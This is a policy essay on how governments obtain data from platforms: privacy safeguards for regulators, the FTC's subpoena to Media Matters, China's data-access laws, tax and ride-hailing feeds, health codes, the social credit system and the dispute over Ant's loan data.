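A regulator can often measure a harm using a small random sample of conversations. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about medicine, a random sample of 1,000 of them will estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. But if one conversation in a million helps someone plan an attack, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and even 20 million conversations would contain only about 20. To find such rare cases, people or software have to search the whole collection, and the same kind of search can also be used to find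 people planning protests.

### Four ways to limit reuse

One safeguard is to give the regulator only aggregates, such as totals and averages. A government cannot look up a passenger in a table of trips per district. But aggregates can still reveal individuals if the regulator can ask many questions. Suppose it learns that 41 drivers in a town earned less than the minimum wage last week, and that 40 did when drivers of red Toyotas are excluded. If only one driver in the town has a red Toyota, the regulator now knows that this driver earned less than the minimum wage.

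Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. A number, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Including or leaving out any one person can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, and the usual method adds noise of roughly three to a count. An error of three hardly matters in a total of 4,000 but makes a total of 4 useless. The guarantee also weakens with each question, and after ten questions the factor can reach e⁵, or about 148.

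Aggregate data does not protect groups, since a table of trips per district can still show police which neighbourhood went to a rally. It is also insufficient when a regulator has to correct a wrong done to one person. New York's taxi commission, for example, needs a driver's own trip records to work out whether that driver was underpaid.

A regulator can analyse detailed records without taking a copy. It writes a program, the company runs it on its own computers, and only the result leaves. This makes it much harder to join the records to a tax register or keep them for some later purpose. But leaving the data with the company doesn't protect people by itself, since Russia's FSB can search Yandex's taxi records on Yandex's own computers. Protection depends on whether the company or a court can see each query, refuse it and stop names from leaving. The regulator also has to make sure that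 the database is real, because Uber once showed officials in Portland a fake version of its app.

An independent auditor can read the company's sensitive records and give the state only the findings. The state then learns that a safeguard failed without learning whose conversation exposed the failure. This keeps officials from casually reusing the records, but a government that can compel a platform can usually compel an auditor too, unless the law forbids it. The auditor may also be too close to the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001 while earning large consulting fees from it. Having the government choose the auditors would reduce that conflict of interest, but an auditor who needs official approval may hesitate to report that a demand was political.

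Deletion deadlines limit how far back anyone can search. If a regulator keeps trip records for 90 days, a new government inherits about an eighth of what it would get under China's two-year minimum for ride-hailing data. Access logs, which record who looked at what and when, make it easier to catch an official who looks up a former partner or a political rival. Neither safeguard prevents misuse within the 90 days, and deleting the original does not remove copies. A log deters people only if somebody outside the agency reads it and has the power to act.

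Deletion can also destroy evidence. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted and did not expect to be kept. The order remained in effect until September. The court later made OpenAI give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

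### Inspection as punishment

These designs limit what officials can do with data, but a demand for information can do damage before the recipient hands anything over. The best-documented recent case involves the FTC and Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the media. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that companies' advertisements were appearing next to antisemitic posts on X. In May 2025 the FTC, under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent it a 16-page demand covering its editorial methods, budgets and communications with other groups. The FTC said it was investigating whether groups had colluded to organise advertising boycotts.

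According to the D.C. Circuit's order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the FTC's demand to Media Matters left out the explanation of the suspected violation that the law requires. Other organisations cut back or ended contact with Media Matters, and the group itself held back from reporting on conditions that the FTC had attached to a merger. A district judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's reporting. In October 2025 the appeals court kept the block in place but stressed that its decision was preliminary and the facts unusual. One of the three judges dissented and called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

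The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026. It said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, while Media Matters accused it of trying to "avoid an adverse decision", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the appeals court dismissed the FTC's appeal on 4 May. The court therefore never gave a final ruling on whether the judge was right to block the demand. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC also dropped similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation.

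Media Matters is not a platform, and the FTC asked about its journalism, which is more sensitive than a ranking rule. But Ferguson's FTC is now using the same legal instrument on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court and has warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes that the demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives appear to confirm the warning. The evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in the Media Matters case. Both companies have disclosed real incidents, OpenAI received a subpoena too, and the FTC says people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify, though a justified investigation can still be selective.

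Courts offer some protection to both sides of politics. In spring 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, and Media Matters said the decision supported its own right to challenge an FTC subpoena before the agency tried to enforce it (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). But going to court takes money, and a company that wants government contracts may prefer to comply quietly.

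Favouring allies is harder to stop, because courts can block a hostile demand but can rarely force an agency to make a demand of a company it favours. Duties that apply to every company above a fixed size leave officials less choice about whom to inspect. If audits are published, as the EU requires for large platforms, outsiders can also notice when a regulator ignores a bad result at a company it likes.

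## What Chinese law lets the state demand and what agencies receive

Media Matters could ask an American judge to block an official demand for its records. A Chinese platform has almost no chance of doing the same when the demand comes from the police or the security services, because those agencies approve their own requests. Chinese law lets the state demand nearly anything, but what it receives depends on which agency is asking. Tax officials now receive reports on sellers every quarter, and transport officials receive ride-hailing data every minute. But police have struggled to get one driver's location in an emergency, and departments of the same city government have refused to share files with each other.

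### The general powers

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) imposes the broadest duty. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets the agencies demand this help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that, unlike Western equivalents, the law does not name the intelligence services, so a company cannot tell from the text which offices may ask. According to Du and Yu (2020), the law's purpose is to gather intelligence on harmful acts with a foreign connection. Such acts could include a Chinese campaigner taking foreign money.

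Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention. A company may report officers who abuse their powers, but only to other officials. The law does not require a judge to approve a request.

The Cybersecurity Law is more specific. It requires internet companies to give the police and state security agencies technical support in protecting national security and investigating crimes, according to China Justice Observer's *How China's Judicial Authorities Access Data of Internet Companies* (2021). The original text set a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for refusing. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). The amendment left companies' duties unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, but it raised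 many penalties. The trade analyst Nigel Cory puts the new maximum fine for severe violations at 10 million yuan, and at 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible (Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

Under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, the police and state security agencies may obtain data for the same two purposes after "strict approval procedures", and whoever holds the data must cooperate. An officer therefore needs a superior's approval but no court order. A company that refuses can again be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Chinese approval. Cory puts the maximum fine for doing so at 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing the Chinese police.

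The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. Officials may handle personal information only as far as their legal duties require, and they must tell the person concerned unless secrecy rules apply or telling them would obstruct the work. *State-Centric Data Governance in China* (He 2023) nevertheless concludes that the government has "mostly unfettered access" to personal data, and cites Articles 63 and 64 of this law for the lack of effective constraints. These articles mainly let data protection officials question a company's staff, copy its records and inspect its premises, so they are weak evidence about the security services. The paper's wider point about weak constraints is stronger, because the law leaves it to a ministry's own superiors to correct the ministry when it takes more data than it should.

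A company can challenge an ordinary administrative fine in court, but Chinese courts do not accept lawsuits over what the police or state security agencies do under the Criminal Procedure Law, which covers most demands for evidence. The four laws limit the purposes for which officials may ask for data, but no one outside the state can enforce those limits.

### Reports to the tax office and the transport ministry

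A company has fewer chances to stall an ongoing data feed to the state than a request about one user. China has built two large feeds of this kind, one for tax and one for ride-hailing.

State Council Decree 810, 国务院's *互联网平台企业涉税信息报送规定* (2025), requires platforms to report the identity and income of those who sell or work through them to the tax authorities. Ride-hailing platforms must also send data to regulators under two sets of transport ministry rules. 交通运输部's *网络预约出租汽车经营服务管理暂行办法* (2016) made connecting to the regulator's system a condition of a licence, and 交通运输部's *网络预约出租汽车监管信息交互平台运行管理办法* (2022) set out how the data must be sent.

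| | Tax reports | Ride-hailing feed |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 20 June 2025, with the first income reports due by 31 October 2025 | 1 July 2022 in its current form |
| Frequency | Every quarter, within a month of its end | Continuous, with a delay of at most 60 seconds for locations and 300 seconds for orders |
| Data | Identities of sellers and workers, types of income, number of orders, refunds, net income | Details of the company, vehicles and drivers, orders, operations, locations, service quality |
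| Recipient | The tax authority | A national platform, which forwards the data to provinces and cities |
| Fine for withholding data | 20,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 and a suspension of business in serious cases | 5,000 to 10,000 yuan, or up to 30,000 in serious cases |

The regular tax reports cover sellers and workers, not shoppers. Platforms do not have to report the income of delivery riders, drivers and domestic workers who owe no tax, but they must still report these workers' identities. If the tax office suspects someone, it can demand that person's contracts and their transaction, account and delivery records. *互联网平台企业涉税信息报送及扣缴申报、代办申报合规指南*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (姜, 袁 and colleagues, 2025), explains that payment companies must answer such demands but do not file quarterly reports.

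Foreign platforms must also report on their Chinese sellers. A platform with no office in China must appoint an agent there to file its reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's New Tax Reporting Rules Are a Game Changer* (2025). Amazon told its sellers on 13 October 2025 that it would begin reporting their identities and income, according to Huld's *China's Tax Authorities Clarify Reporting Requirements for Internet Platforms* (2025).

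The tax office can learn things from these reports that no single platform knows. Workers owe value-added tax once they earn more than 100,000 yuan a month. Someone who earns 60,000 on one platform and 50,000 on another is over the limit, but neither platform can see that. 姜 and colleagues describe how the tax office adds up the amounts and tells both platforms to file on the worker's behalf. This is a modest, legitimate use of combined records, and the same method would work for a person's journeys or contacts.

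Platforms seem to be complying. By 15 October 2025, two weeks before the first deadline, more than 4,100 platforms, just over 60% of those registered, had filed details of their sellers and workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 9,692 filed, 39% more than in the first round, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨税务总局：互联网平台内商户纳税意识逐步增强 刷单炒信等行为减少* (2026). The number of reported sellers rose by only 21% and workers by 19%, according to 刘's *已有近9700家境内外平台履行涉税信息报送义务* (2026), so many of the new filers were probably small.

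The tax agency also says that 37% more sellers now declare and pay tax than before the rules. The share of sellers who declare more income than their platform reported has risen by 26 percentage points since the first round. Sellers may have become more honest because they knew the agency had a second source of information about their income. But some may declare more because they also sell offline, and the agency has good reason to present its first year as a success.

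The ride-hailing feed took longer to work. Since November 2016, licensing rules have required companies to connect their databases to the regulator's system and let transport, telecoms, police, tax and internet regulators "retrieve and query" their data. The wording doesn't specify whether officials can search the databases themselves, as Russia's FSB can with Yandex's taxi service, or must ask the companies for data. In 2018, almost two years after the rules took effect, Didi was still refusing to give Guangdong's transport officials its data. The maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about $4,400, is unlikely to have worried the company. The regulator could also revoke a licence for serious violations, but revoking Didi's would have left many passengers without a ride.

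The 2022 rules made it much harder for companies to hold data back. Companies must send data directly to the national platform, starting at midnight after they receive a licence. The ministry scores the quality of each company's data every month and publishes the results. Local regulators are not allowed to demand the same data again, but they can connect their systems to those of other departments. The rules do not list passengers' names among the data, though a separate technical standard sets the exact fields.

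By then Didi had become easier to govern. On 21 July 2022 it was fined $1.2 billion for illegally collecting and processing data. The ministry could also measure how many of Didi's rides broke the rules. *China tightens data rules for online ride-hailing firms* (Baptista, Goh and colleagues, 2022) reported that 55.4% of Didi's orders complied in June 2022, up from 39.5% a year earlier. Nearly half of the orders therefore broke the rules, and the ministry knew this, but those rides still went ahead. Detailed data did not by itself give officials control, perhaps because fully enforcing the rules would have taken so many cars off the road.

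Other duties give agencies system data. Cory notes that companies handling the personal information of more than ten million people must audit their compliance every two years, and that since November 2025 companies have had to report cybersecurity incidents to regulators as they happen. 国家统计局's *平台经济统计报表制度* (2024) also requires platforms to send the statistics bureau regular figures on their business, and forbids them to refuse or to send the figures late.

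### When police and prosecutors ask

Requests in individual cases have gone less smoothly. In 2020 Bei Jinxin, a senior prosecutor, and Xie Shu, a law professor, published a study of how courts, prosecutors and police obtain data from internet companies. According to China Justice Observer's summary, they found that the duty to help investigators had worked less well than lawmakers expected, because the rules were too general for the situations that arose.

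Their main example is the murder of a Didi passenger in August 2018. The victim's friends called the police, who asked Didi for the car's location. Didi refused because it did not want to disclose its data. Bei and Xie blame the refusal for the passenger's death. A faster answer might not have saved the victim, but almost any privacy law would let a company answer this kind of request at once.

Most companies in the study thought that giving data to investigators harmed their interests. They feared that customers would resent it even when it was legal, and that obeying one country's rules could get them into trouble in another. Requests were becoming more frequent and took up staff and equipment. Companies also worried that investigators would use the data for something else, pass it to other organisations or fail to keep it secure. Once the data is handed over, the law largely leaves its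 handling to the agencies.

Bei and Xie proposed a graded system in which companies would have to answer faster in urgent and dangerous cases, and officials would face stricter conditions for requests that intruded more on someone's rights. Under such rules, Didi would have had to answer within minutes, while a request for a year of someone's messages could have taken longer. In May 2021, China Justice Observer found no sign that the authorities were preparing such a system.

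The study is useful because a prosecutor had little reason to publicize the weakness of prosecutors' powers, though someone who wanted clearer powers would have reason to stress the obstacles. The summary doesn't give figures for how often companies refused or how long they took, so the Didi case may be unusual. The study predates both the Data Security Law, which set fines for refusing, and the state's campaign against platforms. It concerns ordinary criminal investigations, where companies can delay more easily than when a state security officer asks for data.

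### What departments keep from each other

Even a complete data feed is most useful to the agency that receives it. In *The big data bureau*, Lin and Wang trace China's data silos to how its bureaucracy is organised. Most departments answer both to the same department one level up and to the government at their own level. A city court may be unwilling to share records with the city government, and a city's civil affairs department may be unwilling to share its own records with the province. As a result, an environmental protection bureau can fine a company that the market regulator rates excellent. The government has been trying to fix this since the 1990s.

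Since 2015, cities have set up big data bureaus to combine departments' records. Between September 2020 and January 2021, Lin and Wang's team interviewed 14 officials in Hangzhou, Fuzhou, Wuxi and Quanzhou. In principle, every department uploads its data to a main platform run by the bureau. A department that needs other departments' data for a particular task creates a smaller platform, gets the mayor's approval and downloads what it needs. It then uploads any new data it collects to the main platform.

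Hangzhou's City Brain is one of these smaller platforms. The city created it in 2018 to deal with problems such as traffic jams and the uneven supply of medical care. During the pandemic it combined tax, social security, housing and business records to decide which companies could receive subsidies. Businesses got an answer within minutes instead of weeks or months. By July 2020 it had paid out 2.1 billion yuan under 152 schemes.

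City Brain used the government's own records. Lin and Wang do not describe it using what people bought on Alibaba's shops or wrote on WeChat, so it is poor evidence that cities can combine platform data with their files. It does show that joining records can take away a department's power to withhold its data, because the mayor now decides and can open the whole city's files to one department.

Lin and Wang think the bureaus have solved the silo problem only "to a certain extent". Even that may be too optimistic, because the officials they interviewed were responsible for making the system work and came from four fairly prosperous cities. Requiring every department to upload its data also does not ensure that the data is good.

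*Institutional Development of Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* (Xie, Luo and Yarime, 2023) describes a centralised effort in Shenzhen that began with the government's fragmented data and moved on to data held by the rest of society. The city wrote rules on sharing and built open data platforms with technology companies. But the people and organisations involved had too little incentive to provide accurate information, and companies saw little value in sharing theirs.

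The central government has since tried to impose order, announcing a National Data Administration in March 2023 to promote the use of data across the economy and public services. The new body sits under the state planning commission. According to Cory, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, kept control of data security and censorship. He sees a conflict between the new body's aim of circulating data and the regulator's aim of keeping it under control.

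The State Council then issued regulations on sharing government data, which took effect on 1 August 2025. Agencies must list the data they hold and mark each set as open to other agencies, open on conditions or closed. The conditional category gives an agency that does not want to share a lot of discretion. Agencies may not collect data that they can get from another agency. The tax decree also requires the transport, labour, market and internet regulators to share tax-related information with the tax office.

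Evidence from 2026 suggests that data silos between agencies remain. In March, Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, described opening "the aorta of data circulation" as a task for the five years to 2030. According to Cory, the internet regulator had published draft rules in January for classifying financial data that would in effect replace the central bank's own system. This looks like a continuing dispute over which agency has authority. The tax agency's first-year results, which are counts of platforms, sellers and invoices, show it getting more from companies. Their only example of sharing between agencies is one fraud case that it passed to other departments.

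### The health codes

During the pandemic, officials could combine records quickly when their leaders insisted. In early 2020, Hangzhou's health commission and police developed the health code with help from the city's big data bureau. The main platform supplied people's identity numbers, phone numbers, addresses and workplaces. China's three main phone companies supplied data on where people had been over the previous 14 days, and people reported their own symptoms through an app. A yellow code meant seven days of quarantine at home and a red code meant 14, according to Lin and Wang.

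By mid-February, Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, had introduced health codes throughout its territory, and by August the system was spreading across the country. Private platforms also became checkpoints. From 22 August 2022, Beijing required ride-hailing services to register passengers' health codes, according to Global Times' *Chinese regulator summons ride-hailing platforms for operational rectification* (2022).

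The codes succeeded where earlier projects had stalled because every department had the same urgent task, the state owned the phone companies, and people who would not use the app could hardly go anywhere. None of this depended on a technical breakthrough. If officials keep data in silos mainly because they have no strong reason to share it, silos offer little protection in a crisis that frightens the leadership, such as mass protests.

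In 2022, officials in Henan used the same system to turn bank depositors' codes red and keep the depositors from protesting. On 22 June the disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, announced that officials had wrongly given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a location code on arriving in the city. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a picture of a location code that somebody had sent them. The authorities punished five people. The officials did this without AI, using a list of depositors and a system that could already stop anyone from boarding a train.

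The depositors exposed the abuse because they could see the red code on their phones, compare it with other depositors' codes and tell journalists. After a public outcry, the party's own disciplinary system, not a court, corrected the abuse. Someone whose messages the police read in secret has nothing to compare, so the Henan case is weak evidence of how often less visible abuses come to light.

### Security requests

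Cory calls China's system for state access the world's "least constrained". Foreign governments worry most about secret data sharing, which is also the hardest part of the system to observe. In December 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Chinese companies running data centres at home or abroad might have to secretly share data with the state, even where local law forbids it.

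Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, reads the National Intelligence Law more narrowly and thinks it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people actively help gather information. Cory accepts that this may be right but thinks it matters little, since no independent court could hold the agencies to the narrower reading. Cory's argument is persuasive about what companies can prevent, but it does not establish how often the agencies make requests.

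On 17 January 2025, after allegations about TikTok and the shopping platform Temu, China's foreign ministry said that the government had never asked companies or individuals to collect or share data in breach of the local laws where they operate, and never would (Digital Policy Alert's *Foreign Ministry issued a statement on alleged unlawful data sharing*). This denial does not cover data about people in China, where the local law is Chinese. It also does not rule out requests that a foreign country's law allows, and many countries have weak privacy laws or hardly enforce them.

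Vietnam and Indonesia make companies store data locally, but a duty to keep data in a country does not by itself forbid sending a copy to China. Cory therefore goes too far in arguing that Chinese demands for overseas data directly conflict with these rules. Whether a transfer breaks local law depends on each country's privacy rules, and a user in Jakarta would have trouble finding out that a transfer had happened.

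Uber reports how many requests American police make and how often it discloses data, but none of the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia publishes anything similar, according to Cory. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many requests Chinese state security makes, how many users they cover, whether companies ever refuse, or whether officers have their own access to the databases. It can also be unclear who is making a request, because the Cyberspace Administration is both a state regulator and an organ of the Communist Party. An inspection on its authority may serve regulation, the party's political aims or both.

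In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company had not shown that European users' data was properly protected when staff in China accessed it. TikTok said the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never given them any. The regulator could establish that engineers in China had opened the data, but it could not check whether the security services had asked them to.

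## China's social credit system and the dispute over loan data

Courts and ministries publish the rules of China's social credit system and many of its blacklists, so outsiders can study it more closely than the security services' requests to platforms, which they cannot count. Foreign accounts of the system are still often wrong.

In the popular account of China's social credit system, a single AI system watches every citizen through street cameras, bank records and social media, and gives each of them a score. The Ukrainian television channel 2+2 described it this way in September 2026. It said people lose points for jaywalking, playing video games for too long or posting a careless comment, and a low score automatically stops them from buying plane and fast-train tickets. If this were true, China would already be using platform data to punish people without any official making a decision.

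### What the system contains

MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, which draws on about 2,500 official documents, found no such score and no plan to create one. The government uses the name for a loose collection of blacklists, company files and local schemes. The system involves 47 institutions with partly conflicting aims. It grew out of efforts in the 1990s to help banks judge borrowers who had no financial history. From about 2011, officials turned it into a way to enforce laws of all kinds. Communist Party organisations are exempt.

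*Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, likewise finds that what many people think is one centralised system consists of varied local schemes and competing agencies. The parts use different data and have different consequences. Sesame Credit, which people often confuse with the official system, is a private score run by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

| | Data | What can follow |
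|---|---|---|
| Court list of defaulters | Court rulings that someone is able to obey but ignores | Limits on luxury travel and expensive purchases until they pay |
| Regulators' blacklists | Serious breaches of, for example, food safety or pollution rules | Exclusion from some industries, government funds and public tenders |
| Company files | Registration details, permits, penalties, blacklist entries | Stricter or lighter supervision |
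| City scores for residents | Mostly digitised government documents | Loss of small rewards |
| Sesame Credit | Transactions and repayments on Alipay | Loss of perks such as deposit-free car hire |

The court list affects individuals most. It accounted for between 70% and 90% of blacklist entries in the 28 model cities that MERICS examined. *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a guide by the marketing consultancy ChoZan, describes the limits on travel and spending, which are probably the origin of the story about blocked tickets. People get onto this list by ignoring a court ruling, not by making a careless comment.

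Regulators' blacklists multiply the penalties for an offence. A factory that poisoned a river used to answer to one environmental agency, and could sometimes move elsewhere and start again. Now several agencies can act together to punish the factory, its legal representative and the person directly responsible. The blacklists in the 28 cities together named just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' population.

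A small system can still treat people unjustly. A court in Wuhan barred someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, about $85. Some schools turned away children whose parents were on the court list. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected COVID-19 patient. Officials can use blacklists for political repression without AI or platform data, as they did in Inner Mongolia when they threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum.

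City scores come closest to the myth, and some of the stories began as real plans. Officials in Weihai considered using data on jaywalking and running red lights, then decided against it. Suzhou planned to work with gaming platforms to penalise video gamers but never did. The central authorities have since banned punishments for low scores, and taking part is voluntary. About 15% of people in Hangzhou, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu had activated an account, and fewer used one regularly.

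The system also shared data poorly. Regulators' databases passed only 10% to 25% of their blacklist records to the central databases. Some model cities uploaded spreadsheets or pictures of spreadsheets. Many of these cities claimed to have collected more than a billion pieces of information, but MERICS estimated that even they produced only one or two genuine credit records per resident.

Most of these figures date from around 2020. In a study published in October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, still described separate systems, with behavioural ratings for residents in only a limited number of cities. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises the study from a report in the South China Morning Post.

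MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring schemes and notes that the police run separate, far more invasive ones. Disproving the myth of a single score therefore tells us very little about the police schemes, and it does not show that Chinese surveillance is weak in general.

### How Sesame Credit became part of the myth

Sesame Credit is much like the imaginary state score in that software gives each user a number based on what they do on a platform. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Use and Disuse of FinTech Credit*, note that many businesses use this score, for example to waive deposits on car hire or speed up airport security checks. Missing a repayment can lower a user's score.

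The vocabulary made the confusion worse. Official documents use "credit" to cover the ability to repay a loan, obedience to the law and personal honesty, and Ant's marketing used similar language about trust. A foreign journalist who read about a government plan to measure trustworthiness, and then saw a trust score on a Chinese friend's phone, could easily conclude that the two were the same.

China's social credit system might have merged with the big platforms' own credit systems. Officials held early talks with the platforms about joining, but eventually excluded them for fear of unexpected side effects and a public backlash.

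Sesame Credit and the government's social credit system were connected in some ways. Sesame Credit lowered the scores of people who ignored court fines, so a debtor who had already lost access to luxury travel could also lose commercial perks. The platform was automatically adding its own penalty to an official one. But the information went from the courts to the company, and the arrangement did not require Ant to tell the state what anyone had bought. MERICS also reports that major Chinese companies have won contracts to build data platforms for the social credit system, but a contractor that organises the government's records doesn't necessarily add its own customers' records to them.

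### Baihang and the refusal of 2019

The state did want one kind of platform data, the records of who had borrowed money and whether they had paid it back. Its reason was the ordinary one that lenders need to know how much a borrower already owes. Since 2006 the central bank, the People's Bank of China, had run a Credit Reference Center that pooled lending records, mainly from banks, but these did not include much online lending. If someone borrowed 20,000 yuan from each of five apps, each app might see only its own loan and not the total debt of 100,000.

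In early 2018 the central bank licensed a shared credit bureau called Baihang to fill the gap. Its main task was to collect personal credit information from online lenders (Wang, *China Gives Green Light to First Government-Led Personal Credit Scoring Firm*, 2018). Caixin journalist Zhang Yuzhe reports that eight companies, including the credit arms of Ant and Tencent, each received 8% of the shares (*Fourth Personal Credit Bureau Established in Shanghai*, 2025). The central bank expected these shareholders to hand over their data.

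In 2019 Nicole Jao of the news site TechNode, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Tencent and Alibaba were refusing to give Baihang their customers' loan data. Baihang wanted names, ID numbers, phone numbers and credit histories. A Baihang employee said only three of its eight shareholders had agreed to share data. A Tencent employee said that if the central bank had asked, rather than a lower-level body, "then perhaps they would have given it".

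The companies' reported motives had more to do with rivals and investors than with users' privacy. Loan records help a lender judge risk and find new customers (Euronews, 2021), so pooling them would have given away an advantage. A Financial Times column added that Alibaba and Tencent had invested heavily in their own scoring systems, and warned that surrendering data would make them look less independent to foreign investors and the United States. The columnist predicted that the companies would lose to the central bank anyway.

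The refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for Stockmann and Luo's theory that platforms resist because users would otherwise leave. A company protecting its data from competitors can also protect its users, but only while its interests match theirs.

Ant's record also complicates the Tencent employee's remark. Tencent might have obeyed a direct request, but Ant apparently did not, at least for a while. Huabei, Ant's buy-now-pay-later service, sent credit data to the central bank's system from early 2015 until 2018. Sources told Zhang Yukun, another Caixin journalist, that it stopped because Ant's ownership structure had changed (*Ant Group Lending Platform Huabei Resumes Sending Credit Data to PBOC*, 2021). Finextra cites a Financial Times report that in March 2021 Ant was still resisting pressure to give customer data to the central bank.

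### What happened after the halted share sale

By then Ant was in a much weaker position. The authorities had halted its share sale in November 2020, and regulators had summoned it the next month. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* lists the regulators' demands, including that Ant run its personal credit reporting business under a licence.

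In April 2021 regulators published the terms of a five-part overhaul of Ant. Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021), a translation of the central bank's statement, shows that Ant had to break up its "information monopoly" and limit its collection of personal information to what was "legal, minimal and necessary". Ant also had to separate Huabei and its sister service Jiebei, which makes larger loans, from Alipay's payment business.

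Thirteen other companies, including Didi and ByteDance, received similar orders later that month. Caixin's *China’s Fintech Giants Get Until End 2022 to Overhaul Credit Reporting Business* (2021) quotes a source close to the central bank who said that nearly all online platforms offering personal credit reporting were breaking rules from 2013. Regulators had tolerated these violations for years. When they stopped, the companies had little room to argue because almost all of them were already breaking the rules.

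Huabei announced on 22 September 2021 that it was reporting to the central bank again. South China Morning Post's *Ant Group microcredit service Huabei feeds vast credit data* describes this as part of the overhaul that regulators had set for Ant. The work may have begun earlier, since China Banking News' *Ant Group’s Huabei Delivers Big Data to Chinese Central Bank’s Credit System* cites sources who said Huabei started connecting to the central bank's database in 2020.

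The monthly reports are fairly narrow. They include the date someone opened their account, their credit limit, how much of it they have used and whether they repaid on time, but not what they bought or when. Huabei and Jiebei together had about 500 million users in the year to June 2020, so the reports could cover a large part of the adult population.

This data went straight to the central bank's database, not through Baihang. A separate rule now required platforms to go through a licensed bureau when supplying other lenders with information for judging borrowers. Ant was to use a new joint venture called Qiantang. When the central bank accepted Qiantang's application in November 2021, Ant and a state-owned tourism company were each due to own 35%, according to Euronews. Qiantang received its licence three years later, in November 2024, according to Xinhua/KPL's *China approves third firm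 on personal credit reporting* (2024). By then the tourism company held 40.1% and Ant 29.9%, Zhang Yuzhe reports. Two smaller state-owned shareholders bring the state's share to 53.1%.

The licence doesn't show which Alipay records Qiantang receives, and it is unclear what happened to Tencent's loan data. Quartz noted at the time that Ant made no announcement about Jiebei when Huabei resumed its reports.

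### Consent, and what users did

Huabei promised to ask users before reporting on them, but this gave them little choice. Taipei Times (2021) reported that anyone who refused would lose the service, although Zhang Yukun found this unclear. Dong and colleagues add that the notices presented the change as a service upgrade and gave little emphasis to credit reporting, so someone who skipped the small print could agree to it unknowingly. The central bank's credit reporting rules, which took effect in January 2022, are supposed to protect people's rights to be informed, to consent and to complain, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Releases Measures for the Administration of Credit Reporting Services*.

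The announcement still became one of the day's main topics on Weibo. Dong and colleagues followed 137,042 Huabei users from four months before the change to eight months after it. The average amount they paid with Huabei fell by 14%, and Huabei's share of their spending fell by seven percentage points. Users who had missed repayments in the past cut back more than those who hadn't. In a survey, worry about credit records was among the top reasons for not using Huabei.

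Some of the fall may have occurred because regulators had also told Ant to stop pushing Huabei on people paying with Alipay. But the larger drop among past defaulters is hard to explain that way, which suggests that the reporting itself mattered.

This is some of the best evidence that Chinese users change their behaviour when a platform shares their data, and it supports part of Stockmann and Luo's argument. However, these users seem to have worried that a bank would see their debts and refuse them a mortgage, rather than that the police would read their messages. That worry gives people a reason to borrow less on a platform, but not to leave it.

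### Leverage or delay

Three and a half years passed between Baihang's licence and Huabei's announcement. The delay benefited Ant, which kept its knowledge of borrowers to itself while Huabei and Jiebei grew into its biggest earners. But once the state threatened the company as a whole, data sharing resumed less than 11 months after the halted share sale.

The platforms made real gains. The central bank did not get purchase histories, Baihang never got the cooperation it was created to receive, and Ant ended up with almost 30% of Qiantang, a licensed credit bureau. But it is doubtful that Ant's bargaining power won all of this. The regulators themselves had demanded minimal data collection, and a lender's report to a credit bureau doesn't normally need to list what the borrower bought. Ant's share of Qiantang also shrank while the licence was pending.

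Companies can still stay out of new ventures, which is much easier than refusing to supply data. The authorities are planning another personal credit bureau in Shanghai, and Zhang Yuzhe reports that state-owned firms may hold 70% or more of it. ByteDance and Meituan, a delivery company, decided not to invest, and the lender 360 DigiTech was reluctant to join without more influence.

On balance, the platforms delayed state access to their loan data. They could resist a weak body that had no means of punishing them, and they may have influenced how the data reached the state, but they could not withhold it from a central bank backed by the country's leadership.

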